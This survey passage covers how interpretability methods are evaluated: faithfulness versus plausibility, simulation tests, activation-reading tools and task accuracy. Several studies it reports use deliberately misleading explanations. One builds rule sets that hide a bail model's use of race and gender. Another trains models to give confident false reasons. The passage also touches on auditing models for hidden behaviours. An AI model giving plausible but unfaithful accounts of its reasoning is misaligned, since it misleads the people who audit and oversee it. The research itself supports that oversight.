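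Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers should evaluate plausibility and fidelity separately. For example, a text generator trained on explanations written by people and attached to a classifier could give convincing reasons for any output, regardless of how the classifier reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst kind of explanation for a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the classifier used the stated reasons.

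They also argue that human judgement can't show whether an explanation is faithful. People need an explanation because they don't know how the model reasoned, so they can't tell whether the explanation is right or write a correct one for researchers to use as a reference. Human rationales describe how to reach the correct answer, but a model also gives wrong answers, and a faithful explanation of those may contain reasons that no sensible person would mark.

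The first part of this argument is slightly too strong. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models so simple that they knew which words mattered, so they could judge its fidelity on those models. But they compared the explanations with a known mechanism, not with their opinion of what counts as a good reason, so the argument still holds for the overlap scores and ratings that papers normally report.

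Explanations can improve users' performance without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon find the punctuation suspicious and reject the wrong answers. These explanations would be useful but always false, because the model had not relied on the highlighted text.

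*Why do you think that?* (2020) shows how much agreement can change while performance stays the same. It compares two versions of a model that checks claims against source texts by selecting some of the words and then answering from those. Only one version had learned from human rationales.

| | Score on the task | Token F1 with human rationales |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on rationales | 71.9 | 23.4 |
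| Not trained on rationales | 71.8 | 0.0 |

Both versions have the same design, so there is no obvious reason to consider the first version's selections more faithful. Training on rationales made the selections look more like a person's but barely changed the model's performance on the task.

Suppose a radiologist outlines the lungs on an X-ray that also contains a scanner marker, and two methods produce different heat maps for the classifier.

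| Heat map | Pointing game | IOU with the radiologist's outline | Correct about the classifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright over the lungs | Hit | Close to 1 | No |
| Bright over the marker | Miss | 0 | Yes |

A researcher who chose a method by human agreement would discard the method that revealed the fault. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) suggests instead combining the pointing game with a test of whether the highlighted area matters to the classifier. The marker map would fail the pointing game but pass the other test, which would show the researcher that the classifier works, but not in a way a radiologist would recognise.

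Plausibility and fidelity may still tend to rise together. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), GPT-4o rated written explanations on six aspects, including clarity, with human explanations as a reference. Its ratings correlated positively with a measure of fidelity based on interventions inside the network. But the comparison was between models, and larger models tended to write better explanations, so model size could explain much of the correlation. The paper also urges caution because the sample was small. This result might help someone choose between models, but it doesn't show which of two explanations from the same model is more faithful.

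### Accurate explanations that misled law students

If people trust a model because its explanation contains reasons they approve of, a developer can choose an explanation that contains those reasons. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this on bail decisions. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use and which it should ignore. The students objected most to race and gender, and considered earlier jail terms and missed court dates the most relevant.

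Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that did the opposite, using race and gender but neither of the two facts the students wanted. It predicted with 83% accuracy whether defendants would flee or commit another crime. They also built three explanations, each a set of rules that imitated the classifier's outputs. Forty-one of the students each saw one of these explanations or the classifier's real rules, and said whether they would trust the classifier enough to deploy it.

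| Rules shown | Agreement with the classifier's outputs | Students who would trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Race, gender and both relevant facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| None of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Both relevant facts, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

All three explanations matched the classifier's outputs almost perfectly, so differences in fidelity can't explain the differences in trust. The students' written comments suggest that they decided mainly by whether race and gender appeared in the explanation. With only about ten students in each group, the gap between 70% and 88% could easily be chance, but the gap between 10% and either figure is much harder to dismiss as chance. The students were misled even though the instructions had warned them that the explanations showed only correlations.

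The trick works because other facts about a defendant can stand in for race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani use the simplest case in a proof, where two features always have the same value. A model that uses only the objectionable feature then agrees on every input with an explanation that mentions only the acceptable one. The X-ray surrogate that used the lungs failed in the same way, but for the bail model the designers chose the misleading features on purpose. An auditor could expose the bail model by changing only a defendant's race in the input and checking whether the output changed.

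Letting people ask questions may also help. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six other students explore several explanations of the same classifier, including how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the classifier. This is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well the approach works.

The study measured trust with one yes-or-no question about deployment, and nobody had to act on the model's advice. It is still direct evidence that an explanation can match over 98% of a model's outputs, contain the reasons experts want to see, and persuade most of them to trust a model they would reject if they saw its real rules.

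### Labels for internal features

Labels for sparse autoencoder features have a similar weakness. Language models often both write and score these labels. The usual score, as in the comparisons with random baselines, is how often a language model correctly predicts from the label whether a text activates the feature.

Barez and colleagues recommend also checking whether different people interpret the same explanation consistently, using a measure such as Cohen's kappa:

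$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two people agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two people each decide that a label fits 10 of 100 texts, and their decisions agree on 90 texts. They would agree on 82% by chance ($0.1^2 + 0.9^2$), so kappa is only $0.08/0.18 = 0.44$. Even people who agree perfectly can both be wrong. For example, two radiologists at hospital A could both label a feature "pneumonia" when it responds to the scanner marker.

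The label score also tests only what activates a feature, but a feature's role in the model depends on its effect on the output too. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, give the example of a feature that activates on sentences about business and competition but makes the model more likely to write about war. Together, the inputs and the effect suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would reveal alone.

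In the output test, a separate language model chose which of three sets of texts matched a feature's label. The model under study wrote one set with that feature amplified and the other two with random features amplified. Labels based on the feature's effect on the output usually did better on this test than labels based on activating texts, but they usually did worse at predicting what activates the feature. The differences were sometimes as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels that combined both kinds of evidence generally did best.

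*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often the two sides differ. It examines 215 features with well-supported descriptions of both sides in Gemma 2, an open language model.

| Relation between input and output | Share of features | Responds to | Promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai" |
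| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The labels are better than they sound in the usual summary of this result, that 70.7% of features have different meanings at the two ends. Someone who reads "tourism" and expects the feature to promote holiday destinations would be roughly right. The 7% are more worrying, because someone who suppressed the "progress" feature to stop a model from discussing progress might mostly change its spelling and vocabulary. Both figures depend on a language model's judgements, which the researchers reviewed.

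Liu and colleagues also checked their automatic scores for how well a description connects the two ends. Two researchers rated 40 features without seeing those scores, and their ratings correlated strongly with the scores (0.81 and 0.78). A language model can therefore be a reasonable substitute for a human rater. But the researchers and the model saw the same kind of evidence, so their agreement can't reveal an effect that the evidence left out.

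A feature's effect can even depend on how strongly researchers amplify it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model labelled "AI self-disclaimer" because it was most active when the model said it was only an AI. The model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Amplifying the feature did not produce more of them. At a moderate strength, the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher, though often incoherently, and at a high strength the disclaimers disappeared. Amplifying a similarly labelled feature in Gemma produced a clearer change of voice, with the model speaking as "we". The researchers then screened 50 Qwen features and found no further coherent changes of voice, but many outputs had already broken down at the strengths where one might have appeared.

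The quality of an autoencoder's labels is only weakly correlated with how well its features can control the model. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders for *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* and compared their average label scores with how well their features could steer a model towards a chosen concept. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the autoencoder with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers selected the features that most affected the model's next word, the correlation fell to about zero. The steering score also rewards fluent text and following instructions, so a feature with a correct label could still score badly if amplifying it damaged the writing.

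Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, obtained much better results with labels that came from people. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if the feature was active on posts with that tag and inactive on others. Amplifying these features steered the model towards the labelled topic almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method. They also filtered out features with little effect on the output, but this made only a modest difference.

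This is good evidence that a close match with human categories can predict what a feature does. But it applies mainly to the best cases, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 strongest matches in each run and required every tag to be fairly common. Labels for rare behaviours such as deception, which are often the ones that matter for safety, may be much less reliable and still need causal tests.

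Natural language autoencoders, a newer method, use whole sentences instead of short labels. One model describes an activation, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a successful reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description could still be wrong about the activation's role, just as a false story about a person may contain enough detail to identify her.

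Barez and colleagues call the general problem the "faithfulness–understandability gap". Researchers often show that people can understand their explanations but pay less attention to whether the explanations match the model's mechanism, which rewards persuasive explanations. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue, because an explainer may want to persuade people whether or not the model was right.

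### When agreement with people matters

Human agreement is still worth measuring when an explanation is meant to communicate. A complete list of a network's weights is faithful, but it doesn't help people understand the network. If two explanations pass the same fidelity tests, it makes sense to prefer the one readers find clearer.

People who want to contest a decision also need reasons they can understand and answer. Suppose the bank that rejects everyone from one district tells an applicant that her income was too low. She would find this plausible and might spend a year trying to earn more, but the bank would still reject her. If the bank named the district, she could challenge the decision immediately. In this setting, a plausible but false reason is worse than none because it misdirects her effort.

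Agreement with humans is most defensible as evidence about a model when developers want the model to use the same reasons as experts. Li and colleagues propose comparing a model's explanations with human labels to measure how understandable the model is, but only after showing that the explanation method is faithful. If other tests have established that a heat map shows what the X-ray classifier uses, a lack of overlap between the map and the lungs is evidence against the classifier. Without those tests, the lack of overlap might only mean that the map misrepresents what the classifier uses.

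Suppose the developers retrain the classifier with a penalty for heat maps that are bright outside the lungs. The maps would overlap more with the radiologist's outline, but the classifier might have learned to produce acceptable maps while still using the marker. The developers could test this by adding and removing markers without changing the lungs, and then by altering signs of disease in the lungs. If the diagnoses change only in the second test, the overlap supports the claim that the classifier now uses the same regions a radiologist would. Its diagnoses could still be wrong, so the developers would also have to check their accuracy.

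## Simulatability

People may find an explanation convincing and still be wrong about what the model will do. Simulatability tests check for this by asking people to predict the model's outputs. Unlike a judgement about whether an explanation sounds right, a prediction can be checked by running the model.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, an observer sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input and the model's output, and predicts whether a particular edit to the input would change that output. For example, a radiologist might predict an X-ray classifier's diagnosis for the next patient, or whether covering the scanner marker would change the diagnosis. Using a language model as the observer makes large experiments affordable but doesn't show that people could use the explanation.

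The share of correct predictions means little without a comparison. At hospital A, a radiologist who knew nothing about the classifier could diagnose each patient herself and assume that the classifier agreed. If her diagnoses were all correct, she would predict 90% of its outputs. Researchers could show her a worthless explanation and still report 90%. They should therefore report the uplift over an observer without the explanation:

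$$\text{uplift} = \text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}.$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the share of outputs the observer predicts correctly. An observer who starts at 90% can gain at most 10 points, so some researchers divide the uplift by $1-\text{Acc}_{\text{without}}$. Rises from 90% to 95% and from 50% to 75% then each count as half of the possible improvement.

The explanation must not reveal the model output that participants are asked to predict. LIME's output usually includes the model's predicted probability, so anyone shown the explanation for an input can read off the prediction. A fair test shows participants explanations for some inputs and has them predict the model's output on others.

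### Early simulation tests

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, measured speed as well as accuracy. Their information transfer rate is

$$\text{ITR} = \frac{I(Y_h;Y_a)}{t},$$

where $I(Y_h;Y_a)$ is the mutual information between the person's answers and the model's, and $t$ is the average time per answer. Online workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories and film reviews into positive and negative. Some of the texts had three highlighted words, chosen either by LIME or by COVAR, a simpler method based on how strongly each word is associated with the model's outputs. For film reviews, the rate was 0.020 bits per second without highlights, 0.045 with LIME and 0.072 with COVAR.

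Schmidt and Biessmann asked the workers for the correct answer, not the model's prediction, and didn't show them the model's predictions. The model labeled 87% of the reviews correctly, so any highlights that helped workers answer correctly would also bring their answers closer to the model's. With COVAR highlights, the workers' accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.5%.

The highlights also seem to have drawn workers towards the model's mistakes. With COVAR, the transfer rate was higher for the model's answers (0.072) than for the correct ones (0.060), whereas without highlights it was lower (0.020 against 0.028). COVAR had the best score for interpretability, but it also biased workers the most towards the model. Schmidt and Biessmann call this bias overtrust, although the workers did not see the model's answers and so probably could not have decided to trust them.

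Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed a cleaner test. In the forward version, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new inputs, then repeated the predictions after studying the same examples with explanations. In the counterfactual version, they predicted how edits to an input would change the model's output, before and after seeing an explanation of the original output. The model answered half of the test inputs correctly, so students couldn't succeed just by giving the correct answer.

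Hase and Bansal tested whether LIME, three other explanation methods and a combination of all four helped students predict the outputs of models that classified film reviews or predicted people's incomes. Thirty-two students gave over 2,100 responses. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 points on the income data, and a method that compared each input with a similar known case raised it by about 10 points on counterfactual questions. No other improvement was statistically significant. About one of the 20 comparisons would look significant by chance, so even these two improvements are uncertain. The confidence intervals were also wide enough that the study could have missed useful effects. No group repeated the test without explanations, so practice could account for some of the improvement.

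An explanation can fail to help people predict how a model's output will change when its input is edited. In one example, the model classified a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive, and one method gave the presence of that word as a sufficient reason. In the edited review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words were different. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help the students predict that the output would switch to negative.

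The students also rated how well each explanation showed them the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. A modest relationship is still possible, but a researcher who had only the ratings couldn't tell which explanations improved the students' predictions.

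### Models that explain themselves

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which often imply something about other questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, asked people to work out those implications. If a model explains that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers generated a set $C$ of related questions for each explanation, kept those to which the explanation implied an answer, and computed

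$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x'\in C}\mathbf{1}\bigl[h(x')=f(x')\bigr],$$

where $C$ now contains only the questions they kept, $h(x')$ is the answer a reader infers and $f(x')$ is the model's actual answer. They also measured generality, which is higher when the questions are more varied. An explanation about all meat, for instance, has implications for a wider range of questions than one about pork.

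GPT-4 answered that it would be hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. But when asked whether pork belly would be hard to find there, it answered no. The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it misled readers about GPT-4's next answer. Across yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and did not correlate with how plausible people found the explanations.

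The measure can detect bad explanations. When Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify an answer it had rejected, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But they had no comparison group without explanations. Readers might have predicted many of the same answers from the questions alone, so a precision of around 80% doesn't show how much the explanations helped.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) adds a comparison between predictions made with and without a model's explanation. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease or an employee was likely to resign, and explained each answer. Five other language models then predicted the same model's answer to a second question that differed from the first in at most two details. The second question came from the same real dataset, to avoid strange or impossible cases. Across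 7,000 pairs of questions, explanations from every model improved the predictions, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

This is good evidence that a model's own explanations contain useful information. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also reported positive results from a similar before-and-after test with people as well as language models, according to Mayne and colleagues.

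However, most of this information may not come from a model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the strongest GPT-5 models, their own explanations gave 35.9% of the possible improvement and the substitutes gave 31.7%. Self-explanations did better in all five model families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points.

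The average also hides serious failures. Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the car would stay on course, and missed that the sex of the victims mattered.

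*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) casts doubt on whether self-explanations reflect the true causes of a model's decisions. It also notes that a model can give different answers to the same question, so a single run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness by running two models repeatedly. It limited the achievable improvement to 78% for one model and 91% for the other, but their explanations delivered only about 35%, so most of the shortfall must have another cause. A more important limitation is that the models had no clear incentive to hide their reasons, so the results may not apply to a model that has one.

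### Tools that read activations

If a model's own account can mislead, its activations might be a better source. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested whether tools that read activations help an observer predict the effects of edits. To find naturally occurring behaviours, they ran models on thousands of prompts, mostly from real chatbot conversations, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for surprising responses.

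In one case, Gemma-3-27B wrote that a short computer function, called with the values 10 and 2, returned numbers from 2 to 9. The true range was 2 to 11. An AI investigator suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" had caused the error, and changed them to "a" and "b". The error appeared in 26 of 30 responses before the change and 1 of 30 after it.

The investigator usually ran 10 to 15 such experiments for each behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues converted at most four of them into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out everything in between. The false claims were plausible because the investigator had thought those edits worth testing. Language models then helped filter out claims whose causes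 were vague, whose edits changed several things at once, or whose results did not recur. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about a smaller model, Qwen3-8B.

The labels came from these measurements, so they did not depend on whether the investigator's explanation was right. This is a major advantage over tests that compare an explanation with somebody's opinion of the cause.

The observer, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also consult one of three tools up to five times. The tools were an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), a natural language autoencoder, and a sparse autoencoder with labelled features. The table gives the probability that the observer rated a random true claim above a random false one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

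| Information about Gemma | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Gemini did no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone, and it did clearly worse with two of them. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B. Karvonen and colleagues also varied the number of tool calls and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings, but neither helped.

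The natural language autoencoder changed the observer's verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. This shift lowered accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false claims from 74% to 81%, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. The tool's descriptions usually covered both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but explicitly linked the two as cause and effect for only 3 of 479 true claims.

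An earlier run shows how the autoencoder's descriptions can mislead. Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xQc is one, so the observer leaned towards thinking that changing the default would make no difference. In fact, changing it eliminated the behaviour. The descriptions correctly identified a topic related to the name, but that topic didn't cause Gemma's choice.

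These results don't rule out every use of interpretability tools. Karvonen and colleagues let the observer read activations but not change them, because changing the prompt would simply run the experiment, and changing activations could come close to that. This restriction excluded some of the strongest methods for studying causes. Nobody knows how well a perfect observer could do without changing activations. The main target models were also small compared with the best current systems. The same kinds of tools have helped in auditing games, where investigators look for behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into a model.

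Even if these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them, language models can sometimes suggest the same hypotheses without them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. They gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. For these behaviours, finding a candidate cause was easier than knowing which candidate was right.

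Training the models to predict themselves worked better. After training on tens of thousands of claims about its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B predicted the effects of new edits about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the conversation alone. But a different model trained on the same data about Qwen predicted them just as well. Qwen therefore showed no sign of the self-knowledge that gave explanations a small advantage in Mayne and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because both models were still learning general patterns in Qwen's behaviour.

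### The elicitation confounder

An interpretability tool may appear useful because it provides information that ordinary prompting would also have revealed. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the elicitation confounder. For example, suppose an auditor uses a tool to discover that a bank's model rejects everyone from one district. If she could have learned the same thing by asking the model for its reasons, the discovery doesn't show that she needed to look inside it.

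To control for it, they trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to follow known rules. Each model decided whether to buy a car, watch a film or flag a policy violation, based on ten listed facts. Its rule was a decision tree that used one to four of those facts. For example, a model might flag a request if oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70.

Zhong and colleagues gave each model one of three kinds of explanation training. Some models learned to state the facts their rule used, some to give only the decision, and some to give confident reasons from a false rule based on entirely different facts. An observer saw ten inputs with the model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one interpretability method or the model's own explanations. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 new inputs.

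| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation training | Faithful explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

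Reading the explanations worked better than any method based on the model's internals when the explanations were faithful. The two gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 points when explanations were missing or false. Relevance patching, the better of the two, uses a modified gradient calculation to score each input's influence on the decision. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and methods that read intermediate layers gave no reliable benefit.

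The gradient methods seem to have worked because their scores depended on whether the rule used a fact. This accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores for relevance patching, but about 2% for the logit lens, which translates intermediate activations into likely next words. Which fact was being scored accounted for 47% of the variation in the logit lens scores. For example, the logit lens could show that the model had information about a car's colour without showing whether colour affected the decision.

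To predict every decision, the observer needed to know the exact thresholds as well as the relevant facts. Relevance patching raised the F1 score for identifying those facts by about 17 points when there was no explanation training, but it improved prediction by less than 5 points. For rules with four facts, every method's accuracy was close to 60%.

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $D$ be the examples the observer has seen, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's yes-or-no decision. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

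$$\text{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}.$$

The mutual information on the right is the information the tool adds about the decision, given the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the best predictor gives "yes" a probability of $p$, she is right with probability $\tfrac12+|p-\tfrac12|$. When the tool changes her estimate to $q$, her probability of being right increases by at most $|q-p|$. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then limits the average of $|q-p|$.

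If the tool provides 0.02 nats of new information, the limit is $\sqrt{0.02/2}=0.1$, so accuracy can rise by at most 10 percentage points. A nat is a unit of information, and the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question contains about 0.69 nats. A tool that provides only 3% of that could therefore still be quite useful in principle. If the tool provides no new information, the best predictor's accuracy does not improve.

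Observers may overlook a pattern in the ten examples and predict better once a tool highlights it, even if the tool adds no information. A measured improvement therefore doesn't prove that the tool found something hidden. It is stronger evidence of this if the observers were already making good use of the examples and the model's explanation.

The models in this experiment were tiny, and their rules used facts that appeared explicitly in the input. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods which fail under such favourable conditions are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This is a reasonable warning, but a method could be bad at recovering numerical thresholds and still detect something else well, such as a concealed topic.

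Their results also help interpret those of Karvonen and colleagues, who did not test gradient methods. Gradients measure sensitivity to the input, which is close to what a counterfactual question is about, whereas a description of an activation need not contain any information about change. Gradient methods might have done better in that experiment too, although edits to a long conversation are much larger than the small changes gradients describe.

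### Predicting a model and correcting it

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can predict a model also notice when it goes wrong. The four preregistered experiments had 3,800 online participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that added up weighted features, such as floor area and the number of bathrooms.

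In the first experiment, participants saw one of four versions of the model, which used either two or eight features and had either visible or hidden weights. All versions gave the same price for almost every apartment, so differences in behaviour had to come from the presentation. For each apartment, participants guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Another group made estimates without a model.

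People who saw the two-feature model with its weights predicted its output best. They could see that it added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. But people who saw the eight-feature model with its weights predicted worse than any other group, including those who couldn't see the weights at all, which suggests that a complete account of a model can be too much for people to use.

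People were better at predicting the simple model's output, but this did not lead them to use the model better. On ordinary apartments, their estimates were no closer to its predictions than those of people who saw the eight-feature model with hidden weights. They would have been more accurate if they had accepted the model's predicted price.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's estimate was far too high because it added the full amount for each bathroom. All groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one, but people who could see the weights corrected the model's mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then varied the design to find out why.

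| Experiment | Participants | Main difference in design | Did visible weights make people worse at correcting the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

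The second experiment shows that New York's high prices did not cause the effect. In the third, people first estimated all the prices themselves, which may have made them notice the strange apartment before the model's details could distract them. In the fourth, some participants saw a message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. These participants corrected the model more, and visible weights no longer made a significant difference.

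The researchers attribute the harm to the weights drawing attention away from the apartment. Another possibility is that people who had just predicted the model's price accurately stayed close to that number when they made their own estimate. But anchoring on an earlier prediction can't be the whole explanation, because the fourth experiment didn't ask anyone to predict the model's price, and visible weights still did harm when there was no warning.

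These results come from laypeople, one kind of model and a few unusual apartments. Participants received a fixed payment, so they lost no money by overlooking a mistake. Experts with more at stake might examine each case more carefully. But the study is strong evidence against assuming that people who can predict a model's output will also correct its mistakes.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could see from the model's weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, so they created an apartment that exposed the fault. They knew what kind of case to look for and that the resulting price would be absurd. The participants had the same weights, but nobody had asked them to look for faults.

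### Simulating the X-ray classifier

Anyone who learns the marker rule can predict the X-ray classifier perfectly. The table compares a doctor who knows the rule with one who doesn't. Both diagnose every patient correctly, and the doctor who doesn't know the rule assumes that the classifier's output will match her diagnosis.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's accuracy | 90% | 50% |
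| Outputs predicted without the rule | 90% | 50% |
| Outputs predicted with the rule | 100% | 100% |
| Uplift | 10 points | 50 points |

The explanation improves the doctor's predictions of the classifier's output five times as much at hospital B, where the classifier is useless. Without the rule, she predicts its output badly there because she expects sensible diagnoses. A large improvement shows that the explanation corrected her expectations, and in this case the correction should also lower her trust in the classifier.

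Whether she discovers the fault depends on the cases she tries. If she believes that the classifier bases its diagnoses on the lungs, and she tests this on sick patients with markers and healthy patients without them, all her predictions will be correct. Even with 20 random patients from hospital A, there is a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) that she never sees a wrong diagnosis. Testing a healthy patient with a marker would expose the fault, as would covering the marker on a sick patient's X-ray.

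To identify a classifier's errors, a user needs to know the right diagnosis as well as predict the output. A clerk who has learned the classifier's rule can predict every output, including "pneumonia" for a healthy patient whose X-ray has a marker on it. But if he can't read an X-ray, he has no reason to think this output is wrong, and he might assume that the marker is a medical sign.

An overall simulation score can't distinguish the clerk from a radiologist who knows the rule. Researchers could tell them apart by asking observers for both the correct answer and the model's output, then reporting how often observers foresee the model's mistakes. This matters most for accurate models, because an observer who assumes that a model with 95% accuracy is always right will predict 95% of its outputs but none of its errors.

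## Accuracy on a task

Many papers support claims about trust with accuracy on a task, because people usually want to predict a model's outputs for some further purpose. A hospital wants correct diagnoses, for example, and a regulator wants to know about hidden faults. Accuracy can be how often the model is right, how often a person working with it is right, or how often an auditor finds a fault in it. A good score on one of these measures is weak evidence of a good score on the other two.

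### The model's own accuracy

Researchers who propose an interpretable model usually compare it with a black box, a model whose workings are secret or too complex for people to follow. If the two are equally accurate on a benchmark, people can choose the interpretable model without losing accuracy on that benchmark. The comparison doesn't show that either model is trustworthy.

Suppose the interpretable model is the marker rule for X-rays, and the black box is a neural network that has learned to recognise pneumonia from the lungs.

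| | Accuracy at hospital A | Accuracy at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Marker rule | 90% | 50% |
| Neural network | 90% | 90% |

Researchers who tested an interpretable model and a neural network only on patients from hospital A could truthfully report that the two were equally accurate, even if the interpretable model would be 40 percentage points less accurate than the network at hospital B. Even at hospital A, the models could each be wrong about 100 of the 1,000 patients without being wrong about any of the same patients.

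The readable rule still has an advantage, because a radiologist can read it and reject it before anyone uses it at hospital B. Rudin (2018) makes the best-known case for readable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that complex models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data consist of meaningful features, such as a person's age and number of past crimes. Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 facts about each person, but three rules based on age and past crimes predict equally well.

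The simpler model also reduces the chance of human error. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake ($1-0.99^{130}$), compared with 2% of forms with two entries. COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know they have to account for it themselves. Anyone who read the three rules would see the omission immediately.

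Rudin is also sceptical of separate explanations for black boxes. A perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary, as the marker rule does for the X-ray classifier. Any other explanation is wrong for some inputs and gives developers a second model to troubleshoot.

Cynthia Rudin's strongest evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret the results, they found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data was generated, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. That improvement is much better evidence of increased trustworthiness than equal accuracy on a benchmark.

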